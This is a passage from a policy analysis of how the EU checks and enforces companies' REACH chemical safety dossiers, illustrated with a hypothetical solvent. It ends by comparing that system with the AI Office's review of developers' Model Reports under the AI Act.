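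ECHA adopted 115 decisions on testing proposals in 2025. In this procedure, ECHA approves the test method before anyone knows the result, so a company cannot run a badly designed test and then present it as adequate. But the procedure starts only when a company admits that it lacks the data. A and B avoided it by claiming that they had already answered the question through read-across.

The second procedure is substance evaluation under Article 44, in which a member state's authorities investigate whether a particular substance may cause harm. They can seek information beyond what the law requires of every registrant at a given tonnage, which is all that a compliance check covers. If a national authority suspected that S disrupted hormones, it could use this procedure to find out, even if S's dossier were complete.

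National authorities use the procedure sparingly. In 2025 they began 10 substance evaluations and concluded 14, and they recommended considering further measures for 12 of the 14. Over the five years to 2025 they began about seven a year, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*.

### When the data are there but the classification is wrong

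According to ECHA's guide, staff doing a compliance check verify that the classification fits the data in the dossier and follows the rules in CLP.

Article 41 lets ECHA check whether a dossier meets the information requirements. If it doesn't, Article 41(3) lets ECHA require the information needed to make it comply. The required information includes the classification and the reasons for leaving any hazard class blank, so ECHA can demand either if it is missing. But Article 41 doesn't let ECHA write its own classification into the dossier, and a company that defends a dubious classification has still supplied the information.

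ECHA's record fits this reading. By the end of 2017, it had made 2,586 requests in its compliance check decisions. Of these, 420 concerned the identity of the substance, 178 physical and chemical properties, 955 human health hazards, 662 effects in the environment and 367 the chemical safety report. Only four requests fall outside these categories, so ECHA hardly ever made requests about classification, unless it counted them under one of the other headings.

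When a company's classification contradicts the data, ECHA has had to rely on persuasion and on other authorities. In 2010, for example, it wrote to registrants and informed the member states. It can also suggest a harmonised classification. Between 2013 and 2017, it notified national authorities and the Commission of 73 possible candidates, while completing 300 to 350 follow-up evaluations a year. In 2025, it gave member states a shortlist of about 70 substances, though these were drawn from its wider screening work as well as from compliance checks.

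The two problems with solvent S therefore have different prospects. If the new study finds deformed foetuses, CLP requires A and B to review their classifications. If they refuse to change them, a national authority can propose a harmonised classification, and the compliance check will have produced the evidence that the proposal needs.

The dispute over the solvent's toxicity when swallowed is harder to resolve. Both studies are in the dossier, so ECHA has no missing test to request. It can tell B that category 4 does not fit the lower result, but B can reply that the lower result is unreliable. B's milder label could easily remain after a full compliance check. Harmonised classification is unlikely to settle the dispute either, because acute toxicity, unlike reproductive harm, does not normally qualify for it.

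An agency that can demand evidence does not automatically have the power to correct the conclusion a company draws from it.

### How much ECHA gets through

ECHA carried out 214 compliance checks in 2025, covering almost 1,200 registrations and 196 substances. Of these checks, 190 were full and 24 targeted parts of a dossier. (The agency's annual report gives a total of 190, which matches the number of full checks.) ECHA also adopted 208 compliance check decisions. Many of these must have come from checks opened in earlier years, so dividing 208 by 214 does not give a failure rate.

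ECHA did about a third fewer checks in 2025 than in 2024, when it did 313, according to *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*, a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. ECHA's annual report mentions changes in the teams' capacity and IT problems in the first half of 2025. These can't account for most of the drop, because ECHA had planned to conclude only 200 checks that year.

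From 2021 to 2025, ECHA issued 1,198 decisions containing 6,693 requests for information, an average of about 5.6 per decision. The decisions have become much more demanding since the early 2010s, which the number of checks alone does not show.

ECHA checked 16,100 registrations between 2009 and the end of 2025, or 23.5 percent of the total. A year earlier the figures were 15,500 and 23 percent. ECHA checked almost 1,200 registrations in 2025, but the running total rose by only 600, probably because some of them had been checked before.

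ECHA's statistics gave 3,200 checked substances at the end of 2024 but 2,380 at the end of 2025. A running total cannot shrink, so ECHA must have changed what it counted. In the earlier release, it reported coverage as a share of registrations. In the later one, it used a share of the substances registered before 2019 above 100 tonnes a year. ECHA may have left newer or low-volume substances out of the second count, but neither release explains the difference, and subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading. ECHA's five-yearly report of June 2026 puts the share of high-volume substances checked at 34.5 percent.

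ECHA assigned 84 of its roughly 610 staff to evaluation in 2025 and spent about €17 million on it, or about €79,000 for each of 214 checks. The true cost of a check is lower, because the same staff also examined testing proposals, supported substance evaluations and followed up 180 earlier decisions. If they had done nothing but these checks, each would have averaged two or three in the year. Carefully reviewing someone else's safety case takes months of expert work, even when the law specifies which tests the file should contain.

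EEB assumed that a compliance check takes five years on average, but this is an informed guess because EEB lacked accurate data for all the steps. Under the procedure, if ECHA uses its full 12 months on solvent S and no national authority proposes an amendment, A and B will receive the final decision 17 to 23 months after the check began. A proposed amendment adds about two and a half months if the committee agrees, and longer if the case goes to the Commission.

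Then the laboratory has to do the study. EEB says companies get between three months and a few years, depending on what ECHA asked for. If A and B get 18 months, ECHA will have the result roughly three to three and a half years after it opened the dossier. An appeal or an inadequate answer would bring the case close to or past EEB's five years. When EEB looked at ECHA's database in 2022, the oldest decision still in follow-up dated from 2013.

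Those years are in addition to the time S was on the market before ECHA selected it. A and B can sell the solvent during both periods without a label warning of harm to unborn children.

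## What German authorities found when they read the dossiers

ECHA mostly picks out suspicious dossiers to check, but in 2014 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) began reviewing dossiers without selecting them for suspicion. By 2018 it had reviewed more than 3,800, all for substances registered at 100 tonnes a year or more. The German Environment Agency commissioned the work. BfR's verdicts had no legal effect, but the project was much like an experiment to test the quality of companies' own evidence.

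| Part | Tonnes a year | Dossiers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2015) | 1,000 and above | 1,814 | Quick screening |
| 2 (2017) | 1,000 and above | The same 1,814 | Closer look at entries left undecided in Part 1 |
| 3 (2020) | 100 to 1,000 | 2,053 | Quick screening of all, closer look at a random 500 |

### How BfR graded a dossier

*REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015), the first part of the study, started from 1,932 dossiers that ECHA had listed in March 2014. These came from lead registrants and from companies that had opted out of the joint data, and were chosen because they contain the actual studies. The researchers left out 118, nearly all because the companies had used a category approach, which covers a group of substances together.

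They graded the remaining 1,814 on eight endpoints. Three concerned health: damage to genes, toxicity after repeated doses, and harm to reproduction or the unborn child. The other five were breakdown by microbes, breakdown by other processes, build-up in living things, toxicity to aquatic life, and exposure of the environment. (Parts 2 and 3 split reproduction and development into two endpoints and reported environmental exposure separately, which again makes eight.)

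For each endpoint, the screeners followed a decision tree, a fixed series of questions based on REACH's annexes. *Availability of Health and Environmental Data for High Tonnage Chemicals under REACH* (Springer, Herrmann and Sittner, 2015) gives the tree for repeated doses as an example. The screener first looked for a chronic study, which lasts a year or more, and if there was none, for a 90-day study. A valid study in rodents was enough. Without one, the screener looked for a proposal to run the test, and then for substitute data or a reason to omit the test.

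Apart from testing proposals, which Part 1 counted separately, each endpoint received one of three grades:

- "Compliant" meant that the dossier contained the required study, or that the law clearly did not demand one.
- "Non-compliant" meant that it contained neither an acceptable study nor a substitute or justification.
- "Complex" meant that the screener could not decide, usually because the company had offered a substitute or justification that needed a closer look.

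A single non-compliant endpoint made the whole dossier non-compliant, whereas a compliant dossier had to pass on all eight.

The screeners spent less than an hour on each dossier, so they accepted the company's own reliability score for each study and did not examine the company's declared departures from the test guideline.

### One compliant dossier in 1,814

Part 1 graded 58 percent of the dossiers non-compliant and 42 percent complex. Exactly one dossier was compliant on every endpoint.

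The single pass makes the dossiers look worse than they were, because one complex entry was enough to stop a dossier from being compliant. Of all the endpoint entries, 23 percent were compliant, 13 percent non-compliant and 62 percent complex, and the rest were testing proposals. A company that avoided animal tests, as REACH prefers, would usually get at least one "complex". Grading AI developers' reports by checklist would probably leave even more entries undecided, since few of the developers' tests have a recognised guideline to compare them with.

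Dossiers failed most often on damage to genes, where the failure rate was 28 percent. In nearly all of these failures, the company had left out a required study without giving an adequate reason. Across the health endpoints, between a quarter and a third of the failures involved a test on a material that was unclearly identified or did not match the registered substance. About a fifth to a quarter involved a study that the company had not linked to an accepted guideline. Some of these were probably sound older studies with poor paperwork.

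Springer and colleagues also compared their health results with ECHA's decisions on 31 of the dossiers and found that the two largely agreed. The comparison is small, but it suggests that a reviewer using a decision tree for an hour can find many of the gaps that a full compliance check would.

### What was in the undecided entries

In the second part of *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) re-examined 6,923 of the undecided entries. For a read-across, they checked whether the dossier contained a suitable study on the other substance and gave a reason for treating the two as similar. They did not judge whether the reason was scientifically right.

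Even on this lenient test, 33 percent of the entries failed, 24 percent passed and 43 percent remained undecided. The researchers then examined some of the harder cases, such as those that combined several weaker pieces of evidence. By the end, the failure rate ranged from 12 to 61 percent depending on the endpoint. It was highest for toxicity to aquatic life, followed by developmental toxicity at 50 percent and damage to genes at 43 percent.

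For developmental toxicity, 900 of the 1,814 dossiers had a potential gap. In 294 of them, the company had not explained why it lacked the study in a second animal species that REACH requires at this tonnage. Other dossiers contained a justification that did not meet the legal criteria. Some companies could have closed the gap with information they already held, so not every potential gap means that an animal test is missing.

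The researchers also took a random sample of dossiers to check what the laboratories had tested. In 28 percent of the most important studies, the test material did not match the registered substance, and in another 6 percent the researchers could not tell whether it matched. The problem was much worse for substances whose composition varies from batch to batch or is partly unknown. Many of these companies had probably intended a read-across and forgotten to label it as one, but someone reading the dossier could not be sure.

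### The middle tonnage band

*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020), the third part, covered substances at 100 to 1,000 tonnes, using dossiers that companies had submitted by March 2017. In the random subset of 500, on average 45 percent of endpoint entries were compliant, 24 percent non-compliant and 31 percent undecided.

Slightly different numbers are also in circulation, because BfR (2018) released interim averages at a workshop before the work was complete.

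| Tonnes a year | Results | Compliant | Non-compliant | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and above | Interim | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| 1,000 and above | Final | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Interim | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Final | 45% | 24% | 31% |

Between the interim and final figures, most of the change in the middle band was from "undecided" to "non-compliant", while in the upper band more of it was to "compliant". The entries still undecided could therefore turn out to be either compliant or non-compliant.

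Better dossiers explain only part of the middle band's better results compared with the upper band. Companies in the middle band need a developmental toxicity study in only one species, and their compliance rate on that endpoint was 56 percent, against 19 percent in the upper band. Part 3 also counted proposals to run a test as compliant, while Part 2 counted them as undecided. Oertel and colleagues nonetheless saw a real improvement in read-across, perhaps because ECHA had published detailed guidance on it in 2015.

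Results differed widely between endpoints. For reproductive toxicity, 76 percent of entries remained undecided. REACH requires the main study in this band only if other tests have given warning signs, and checking for those signs would have taken too long. Toxicity to aquatic life again had the highest failure rate, at 46 percent.

In the initial screening of all 2,053 dossiers, only 12 percent of entries relied on a standard test of the registered substance itself. Companies mostly submitted substitutes for such tests or justifications for omitting them. Of the read-across arguments, 61 percent passed the formal check. ECHA accepts a smaller share of these arguments because its staff also judge the science.

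Solvent S, at 150 tonnes a year, would have fallen into this band. Its read-across would probably have failed even the formal check, because it relied on only a screening test of solvent T. If suppliers A and B had instead cited a full developmental study on T and added a plausible paragraph about the two molecules, BfR would have graded the entry compliant, even if the body breaks down S and T into quite different products.

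### From entries to dossiers

BfR's 2018 summary describes the interim failure rate in the upper band as 32 percent "of the dossiers", averaged over the eight endpoints. Because a dossier could fail on any of these endpoints, the figure does not mean that two-thirds of the dossiers were free of failures.

If each of the eight endpoints failed independently 24 percent of the time, which is the final average in the middle band, about 11 percent of dossiers (0.76 to the eighth power) would pass or remain undecided on all eight. The other 89 percent would have at least one failure.

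Failures cluster in some dossiers because a careless company is likely to make several mistakes and may use the same weak read-across for several endpoints. This leaves more dossiers clean than if failures were independent, so the true figure is below 89 percent.

In Part 1, 58 percent of dossiers failed on at least one of the eight endpoints. If failures on different endpoints had been independent, the same failure rates would have put that figure at 67 percent. The 1,814 dossiers had, by coincidence, 1,814 failures in total, all of them in 1,043 dossiers. About a fifth of those 1,043 failed on three to five endpoints.

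Oertel and colleagues give only a minimum for the middle band. At least 46 percent of its dossiers had a failure, because 46 percent failed on aquatic toxicity. The true share is probably between 46 and 89 percent. By the same reasoning, at least 61 percent of dossiers in the upper band had a failure by the end of Part 2.

One regulator may therefore report that "a quarter of the evidence is inadequate" and another that "most files are inadequate" when both are describing the same files. The gap between the two figures grows with the number of hazards each file must cover, and the same would apply to an AI developer's report on several dangerous capabilities.

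### ECHA's 69 percent and Britain's 13 checks

ECHA itself reported a higher rate of non-compliance than most of the German figures. By the end of 2013 it had concluded 1,130 checks on dossiers above 100 tonnes from the first registration deadline, and 69 percent of the dossiers it checked were non-compliant, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. Geert Dancet, then ECHA's executive director, warned against reading too much into this rate, because ECHA had aimed most of its checks at the dossiers with the most obvious problems.

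Suppose 300 of 1,000 dossiers have a serious gap, and software flags 200 dossiers, 140 of which have such a gap. If the agency checks only the flagged dossiers, it will report a failure rate of 70 percent, although the rate is 30 percent overall and 20 percent among the dossiers it didn't check. Better software would raise the reported rate even if the dossiers stayed the same, so a rising rate may mean only that the agency has become better at choosing which dossiers to check.

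ECHA's figure is also biased in the other direction. About 70 percent of the checks covered only part of a dossier, so a dossier could pass on that part and fail elsewhere. This may be one reason why the 69 percent is not far above the German minimum of 61 percent for the upper band, even though BfR did not single out suspicious dossiers. ECHA and BfR also used different criteria, so subtracting one figure from the other would not measure the effect of selection.

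Britain has had its own version of REACH since 2021, run by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* records 13 completed compliance checks that year, six of which (46 percent) led to requests for more data. A different result for just one dossier would have changed that rate by nearly eight points. From 2021 to 2025, HSE completed 51 checks, and 11 of them (22 percent) led to requests.

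These figures don't show whether British dossiers are better than EU ones. HSE checked only substances that nobody had registered in the EU before 2021, because transitional rules still allowed most of its other dossiers to contain little data. All 13 substances in 2025 were below 100 tonnes, where the law requires fewer studies. But HSE has now checked 44 percent of the eligible dossiers, and the more it checks, the less its choice of dossiers can distort the result.

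### Missing data and understated hazards

BfR looked for gaps in the evidence and did not systematically compare classifications with the data, so a non-compliant entry does not mean that the company understated a hazard. The missing test might have shown that the substance was harmless, or the company might already have put the right warning on the label.

Some dossiers contained contradictions. REACH lets a company skip the 90-day study if a 28-day study already shows toxicity severe enough for a hazard classification and the company can use it to estimate what a 90-day study would have found. Oertel and colleagues often found that companies using this exemption had not made the estimate or had not classified the substance. A company that had not classified it was citing severe toxicity to avoid a test while leaving that toxicity off the label. Such cases must have been few, since only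 35 waivers in the sample relied on any exemption specific to this endpoint.

Missing test data can also help a dossier pass the check on environmental exposure. In the middle band, 722 of the 2,053 dossiers passed this check because the substance had no classification or property that would require an exposure assessment. If a substance has no classification because nobody has done the relevant test, the company doesn't have to estimate exposure either.

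The researchers suspected that gaps in the dossiers meant some of the most worrying chemicals were being missed, those that persist in the environment, build up in living things and are toxic. They found ten such substances among the 2,053, or about 0.5 percent. Strempel and colleagues had estimated in 2012 that about 3 percent of the EU's existing substances might qualify, but the two groups of chemicals differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

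The German study did not follow its dossiers long enough to measure how often new data lead to a stricter classification, which would be the most useful figure. In one example, HSE evaluated N-butylbenzenesulphonamide and then began preparing a proposal for a mandatory classification because the data suggested harm to sexual function and fertility.

Between 2013 and 2017, ECHA put forward 73 substances for possible harmonised classification, or between 4 and 5 for every 100 evaluations it carried out to follow up its earlier decisions. This is a very rough measure of how often labels were wrong, because it misses companies that changed their own classifications after seeing the new data and includes candidates that the EU may never have classified. The evidence of gaps in dossiers is therefore much stronger than the evidence of wrong labels.

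### The industry's reply

The German chemical industry association (VCI, 2015) called the criticism in Part 1 largely unjustified. It objected that BfR had judged dossiers from 2010 by guidance from 2014. Companies had written the dossiers while ECHA was still developing its guidance and software, and some fields that BfR expected to be filled in did not exist yet.

This is partly fair, especially for read-across. But REACH obliges companies to keep their dossiers up to date, and BfR checked the versions on file in March 2014, more than three years after the deadline. VCI said that companies added new safety findings at once but put off purely formal updates until they had another reason to revise the dossier. A change of format is unlikely to explain why a study is missing without explanation.

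VCI also pointed out that a company which lawfully replaced an animal test could be rated "complex" at best. VCI was largely right about Part 1, and the single compliant dossier should not be used as evidence of how many companies obeyed the law. Part 2 addressed this objection by examining the substitutes, and more of them failed than passed.

People screened the dossiers, using software to guide them and record their answers, so VCI was wrong to describe the screening as automated. But an hour per dossier is too short for the careful reading VCI wanted experts to do. VCI's complaint that BfR had not consulted the companies is stronger. A company could have explained in a sentence that it had intended a read-across, and BfR would have had fewer false failures.

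The industry later began its own review, a voluntary programme run by Cefic, the European chemical industry association, in which companies re-examine their dossiers. Warmington (2025) notes in *CEFIC releases progress report* that lead registrants and companies that file individually have re-evaluated 5,833 dossiers since 2019. Companies had updated or planned to update about 73 percent of the dossiers they re-evaluated in 2024.

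An update may be anything from a clearer description of the substance to a new animal study, so that figure is not a failure rate. The companies also volunteered, so they may be more careful than the rest. In 2024, the updates for 202 substances involved the more demanding studies that REACH requires above 100 tonnes, which is a better sign of serious gaps. Lead and individual registrants re-evaluated 949 dossiers that year, so this is about one substance for every five dossiers.

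## What happens when a company fails the check

ECHA reviews what the company has sent only after the deadline in its decision has passed. It then either closes the case or passes it to the authorities of the country where the company is based. Only those authorities can impose a penalty.

In 2024, ECHA finished checking whether companies had provided the information it had requested on 241 substances, according to a summary of its figures in the National Law Review, a legal news site. Companies had done so in about 70 percent of cases, and ECHA referred the other 30 percent to the member states for enforcement. That is a high failure rate for companies that had received a binding decision specifying the missing data and a deadline, although some may only have been late.

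ECHA has also fallen behind on its part of the work. In 2025 it completed 180 of the 200 follow-ups it had planned, and CIRS Group lists a follow-up backlog among the problems described in the agency's June 2026 report.

### Possible outcomes for solvent S

Suppose suppliers A and B have reached the deadline for providing the developmental toxicity study on solvent S. ECHA's fact sheet for companies, *Suivi des décisions d'évaluation des dossiers* (2021), describes what can happen next.

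| What A and B send | What ECHA does | New deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| A sound study of S | Closes the case | Not needed |
| A read-across that ECHA accepts | Closes the case | Not needed |
| Nothing, a draft report or a plainly unreasonable substitute | Notifies the national authority directly | No |
| A study with doses that were too low, or a read-across that ECHA rejects after examining it | Adopts a follow-up decision, then notifies the national authority | No |
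| A sound study whose results show that another test is needed | May adopt a new decision | Yes |

A case takes much longer to reach an inspector if the company submits a poor study than if it submits none. The follow-up decision goes through the same rounds of comments as the original, and ECHA notifies the national authority only after the three-month appeal period ends. On ECHA's usual timetable, the notification comes 8 to 14 months after the draft follow-up decision. A and B could therefore gain about a year by sending something that looks plausible. They remain in breach of the original deadline during that year, but this matters only if an authority penalises them for it.

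ECHA cannot extend the deadline for a company whose laboratory is running late. The company should explain the delay in its dossier, and the national authority then decides whether the explanation justifies the delay.

### Germany v Esso Raffinage

For years it was unclear how much of this ECHA could decide and how much it had to leave to the national authorities, until a dispute about a study in rabbits settled the question.

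Esso Raffinage, a French company, had registered a substance used in industrial products. ECHA opened a compliance check in July 2010 and in November 2012 ordered Esso to provide several pieces of information within a year, including a prenatal developmental toxicity study in rabbits. Esso did not challenge the decision. On 6 November 2013, the day of the deadline, it sent ECHA other information that had not required animal tests, which it described as an alternative to the rabbit study.

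Nearly 17 months later, ECHA sent the French environment ministry a letter headed "Statement of Non-Compliance". ECHA declared that Esso had breached REACH and asked the ministry to enforce the decision. An annex explained why Esso's alternative had not convinced ECHA. Esso sued to have the letter annulled.

Esso won in May 2018. The General Court of the European Union found that ECHA had definitively assessed Esso's documents, which amounted to a formal decision. ECHA should therefore have followed the full procedure for decisions, starting with a draft (press release, *Judgment in Case T-283/15 Esso Raffinage v European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)*, 2018).

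Germany appealed, with support from France and the Netherlands. It argued that the letter was only advice and that the French authorities alone could decide what to do about Esso. ECHA now sided with Esso. It had lost the case about its letter, but the judgment also held that ECHA's findings were legally binding.

The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 21 January 2021* (2021), holding that ECHA alone evaluates registration dossiers. If ECHA finds that a dossier breaks the rules, the finding binds both the company and the national authority. The national authority can choose only the kind and size of the penalty. This means that some thirty national authorities don't have to repeat a toxicological assessment, and a company can't argue the science again before a more sympathetic official.

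Germany also argued that ECHA should not have to examine a substitute after ordering a specific animal test. The judges disagreed, because REACH allows animal tests only as a last resort. They held that a registrant has both the right and the duty to use other methods whenever possible, even after ECHA has ordered an animal study. If the substitute does not meet the rules, the registrant must still submit the study by the original deadline.

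Germany had warned that potentially dangerous substances would stay on the market during the long procedure this required. The judges replied that the procedure would not last indefinitely, since ECHA can end it with a definitive finding. That is true, but it can still take far too long. The judgment came ten and a half years after ECHA had opened the dossier, and neither court had decided whether Esso's substitute was good enough. If ECHA still wanted to find Esso in breach, it had to adopt a new decision.

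Most cases should be quicker, because the courts have now answered the question that made Esso's case take so long. The ruling still protects companies that are ordered to run one test and argue for a different one instead. A regulator that orders an AI developer to run a particular test would need to settle in advance whether it has to consider a substitute, and how quickly.

### What the national authorities do

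The judges described enforcement as a duty of the national authorities, which must carry out checks and impose "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties. ECHA used milder language in the guide it issued the following year, inviting the authorities "to consider enforcement actions, where appropriate".

In 2019 ECHA asked national authorities to give its decisions priority, as Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA to prioritize REACH enforcement* (2019) reports. It had also begun to address each decision to every registrant with a deficient dossier, instead of mainly to the lead registrant. This makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by relying on the others, but it also splits enforcement between countries. If one registrant is in France and another is in Poland, two authorities have to act on the same missing study, and each applies its own country's penalties.

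There is little public evidence of what happens after ECHA hands over a case. ECHA reports that in 2025 it promptly passed on every notification of a failure to respond, but this measures only the handover. Chemycal's *Enforcement authorities to focus on evaluation decisions*, a news item from 2019, says that inspectors had "effectively enforced" ECHA's decisions since 2013. But the national authorities had only just agreed then to try out voluntary annual reports to ECHA on their enforcement. Without such reports, it is hard to see how anyone could have known whether enforcement was effective across the EU.

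The best evidence on penalties comes from another part of REACH, which requires companies to have an authorisation to use some of the most hazardous substances. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, studied how France, Germany and Spain enforced these authorisations. It criticised the use of written advice or a formal notice as the harshest sanction, citing France's treatment of the most serious cases. It also found that national authorities in federal countries had no oversight of enforcement, which the regions carried out.

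Using a highly hazardous substance outside the terms of an authorisation seems worse than failing to file a study, so companies with poor dossiers probably aren't treated more harshly than companies that breach an authorisation. If the first sanction is a formal notice, A and B lose nothing by waiting for it before they commission the study, and they postpone both the cost and a possible warning label. Higher fines alone would not change this if companies thought them unlikely or expected them only after several years.

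### Why the registration stays valid

A and B can normally keep selling the solvent throughout this process, because failing a compliance check does not cancel their registration numbers. *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS, states that ECHA has no legal mandate to revoke market access based on its compliance checks.

This is somewhat at odds with the Esso judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that a company must register its substance in accordance with the information requirements, and that Article 5 makes this a condition for continuing to sell it. A company with a deficient dossier can therefore be in breach of "no data, no market" while holding a valid registration number. National authorities must enforce Article 5, but until one does, a customer who looks up the solvent will find it registered.

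ECHA does withdraw registrations for other reasons. In 2025 it issued 206 decisions invalidating or revoking registrations, and it says it has procedures for circumstances such as companies that no longer exist and EU sanctions. A company also has to pay a fee before it gets a registration number, so an unpaid fee can keep a substance off the market more reliably than a missing toxicity study.

Regulators have reasons to be cautious about revoking registrations. The company may be right that it doesn't need the missing study. Many companies may also share the same data, so revoking every registration that depends on one bad read-across could cut off the whole supply of a chemical that other manufacturers need. But a regulator could give customers time to find a replacement, or revoke registrations only after the appeal has failed. Under the present rules, the company keeps its registration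 even after a failed appeal.

### The duty to update

REACH also requires companies to update their dossiers when they learn something new, without waiting for a compliance check. If this worked well, ECHA would need to check fewer dossiers.

According to CIRS Group, companies submitted 45,189 updates from 2021 to 2025, or about 9,000 a year. ECHA's figures on compliance checks imply a total of roughly 68,500 registrations, so the average registration gets an update every seven or eight years. This average doesn't measure how many companies break the rule, since some have nothing new to report and others file several updates in a year. But ECHA's June report lists a lack of timely updates among the obstacles to evaluating chemicals, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

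Hammon reports in *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry* that an earlier study for ECHA found that companies failed to update their dossiers because they didn't know they had to, were unsure who was responsible or lacked the resources. These explanations are believable, especially where dozens of companies share a dossier and each can assume that the lead registrant is dealing with it.

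B also has an incentive to withhold unfavourable results. If its own laboratory finds that solvent S harms unborn rats, an honest update will put a more serious warning on B's drums. If B doesn't report the result, ECHA has no easy way to discover it, because a compliance check can reveal that a required study is missing but not that a company has an extra study it hasn't disclosed.

### The revision that the Commission dropped

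In October 2020 the Commission announced a revision of REACH. The revision's aims include better compliance of registration dossiers, tighter control of imports and simpler procedures for restricting substances, according to the Council of the European Union's background paper for ministers, *REACH Regulation* (2026).

By 2025 the plans included limiting each registration to ten years, allowing ECHA to revoke registrations and strengthening its checks. These changes would have made delay risky for A and B, who had previously benefited from it. They would have had to renew their registration at a fixed date, whether or not ECHA had selected their dossier, and could have lost it by refusing to supply the study. The expiry date would also have helped enforce the duty to update, because a company could no longer have left a dossier from 2010 untouched and stayed on the market.

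The Commission never published the proposal. On 26 September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the impact assessments behind the Commission's proposals, rejected a first version, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the EU's environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision.

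Roswall said that industry needed certainty and predictability, and that reopening REACH would not help (Ranger 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). The German industry association VCI welcomed the decision, arguing that the EU already has one of the strictest chemicals laws in the world and that companies need less bureaucracy. Chemical producers were also struggling with high energy costs and foreign competition.

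In October 2025 the member states' leaders called for REACH to be revised to make the chemical industry more competitive, and in December their ministers again called for it to be revised and modernised. By the following April, member states, notably Germany, were increasingly pressing the Commission to leave the law alone. The shift is easier to explain if governments had wanted a simpler law and came to fear that a revision would make it stricter.

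Environmental and other civil society groups opposed the decision and blamed industry lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). Industry had better access by this count, but that doesn't prove the meetings changed the outcome.

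Industry had a reasonable point about uncertainty. Once the Commission proposes to amend a law, Parliament and the member states can add changes of their own, and companies may wait years to learn which rules will apply to a new plant. The argument about competitiveness is weaker where dossiers are concerned. A company that pays for a proper study competes with companies that put theirs off, so letting poor dossiers stand rewards the wrong firms. (The ministers' paper complains about foreign competitors that ignore EU rules, but the same reasoning applies to European ones.)

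The Commission now intends to change REACH through comitology, a procedure in which a committee of member states helps it amend the technical annexes. The National Law Review article predicts that the Commission could still require more data on low-volume substances this way, but that changes to the registration procedure are ruled out. Companies may therefore have to include more data in their dossiers, with no change in the consequences for leaving data out.

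### Inspections of imports

The Commission also promised better enforcement against non-compliant products from outside the EU. In a recent enforcement project, inspectors in 29 European countries carried out 2,603 checks on imported substances, mixtures and consumer goods. They found that 16 percent of the restricted substances they checked broke the rules. One in three of the substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, and an importer may not know everything that is in a finished mixture. Among substances imported on their own, only 7 percent lacked registration, according to 3E's *Concerning REACH Violations*.

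The inspectors chose these imports because they expected breaches, so the failure rate is probably higher than among imports in general, as with ECHA's compliance checks. The paper for ministers nonetheless says the project "confirmed the scale" of the compliance gap.

These inspections mostly dealt with a simpler failure than a bad read-across, since an inspector can look up whether a registration exists without judging the data behind it. The inspectors could also stop some of the goods before anyone sold them, which ECHA cannot do in a compliance check. When they found a breach before customs had released a product, they almost always kept the product out or made the importer correct the problem first, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026).

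## The EU AI Office and developers' Model Reports

The closest AI counterpart to a REACH dossier is the Model Report, in which a developer explains to the EU why it considers a model safe enough to release. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. ECHA has been checking dossiers for 18 years, but the AI Office has been able to enforce the 2024 AI Act's rules on these models only since 2 August 2026, four months ago. Much more is therefore known about the office's rules than about its results.

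### Which models count

The Act's strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which are at least as capable as the most advanced models and could therefore do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Act uses training computation much as REACH uses tonnage. Companies can count both, but both are only loosely related to how dangerous a product is.

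Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, along with a statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting.

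Signing the Code is voluntary. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the best-known developer that hasn't signed, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Developers that haven't signed have the same duties under the Act but must show compliance another way, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information. The Model Report comes from the Code, so Meta doesn't have to write one in this form.

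The chairs drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. If the Commission does neither, the AI Office could end up like ECHA, with more files than it can read.

### What goes into a Model Report

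The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory must also look for other risks. For each of the four, the signatory defines tiers of risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

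The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to show everything the model can do. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code specifies the form of the thresholds but lets each developer choose how high to set them.

The Model Report documents all this in five parts.

| Part | What the developer provides |
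|---|---|
| Description | How it built the model, what the model can do, the expected uses, the versions on offer and the instructions the model should follow |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, and how the company reached its decision |
| Evidence | All relevant test results, how it ran and scored the tests, the safeguards and their limits, protection against theft, and plans for the next six months |
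| External reports | Any available reports by external evaluators, or the reason there was no evaluator |
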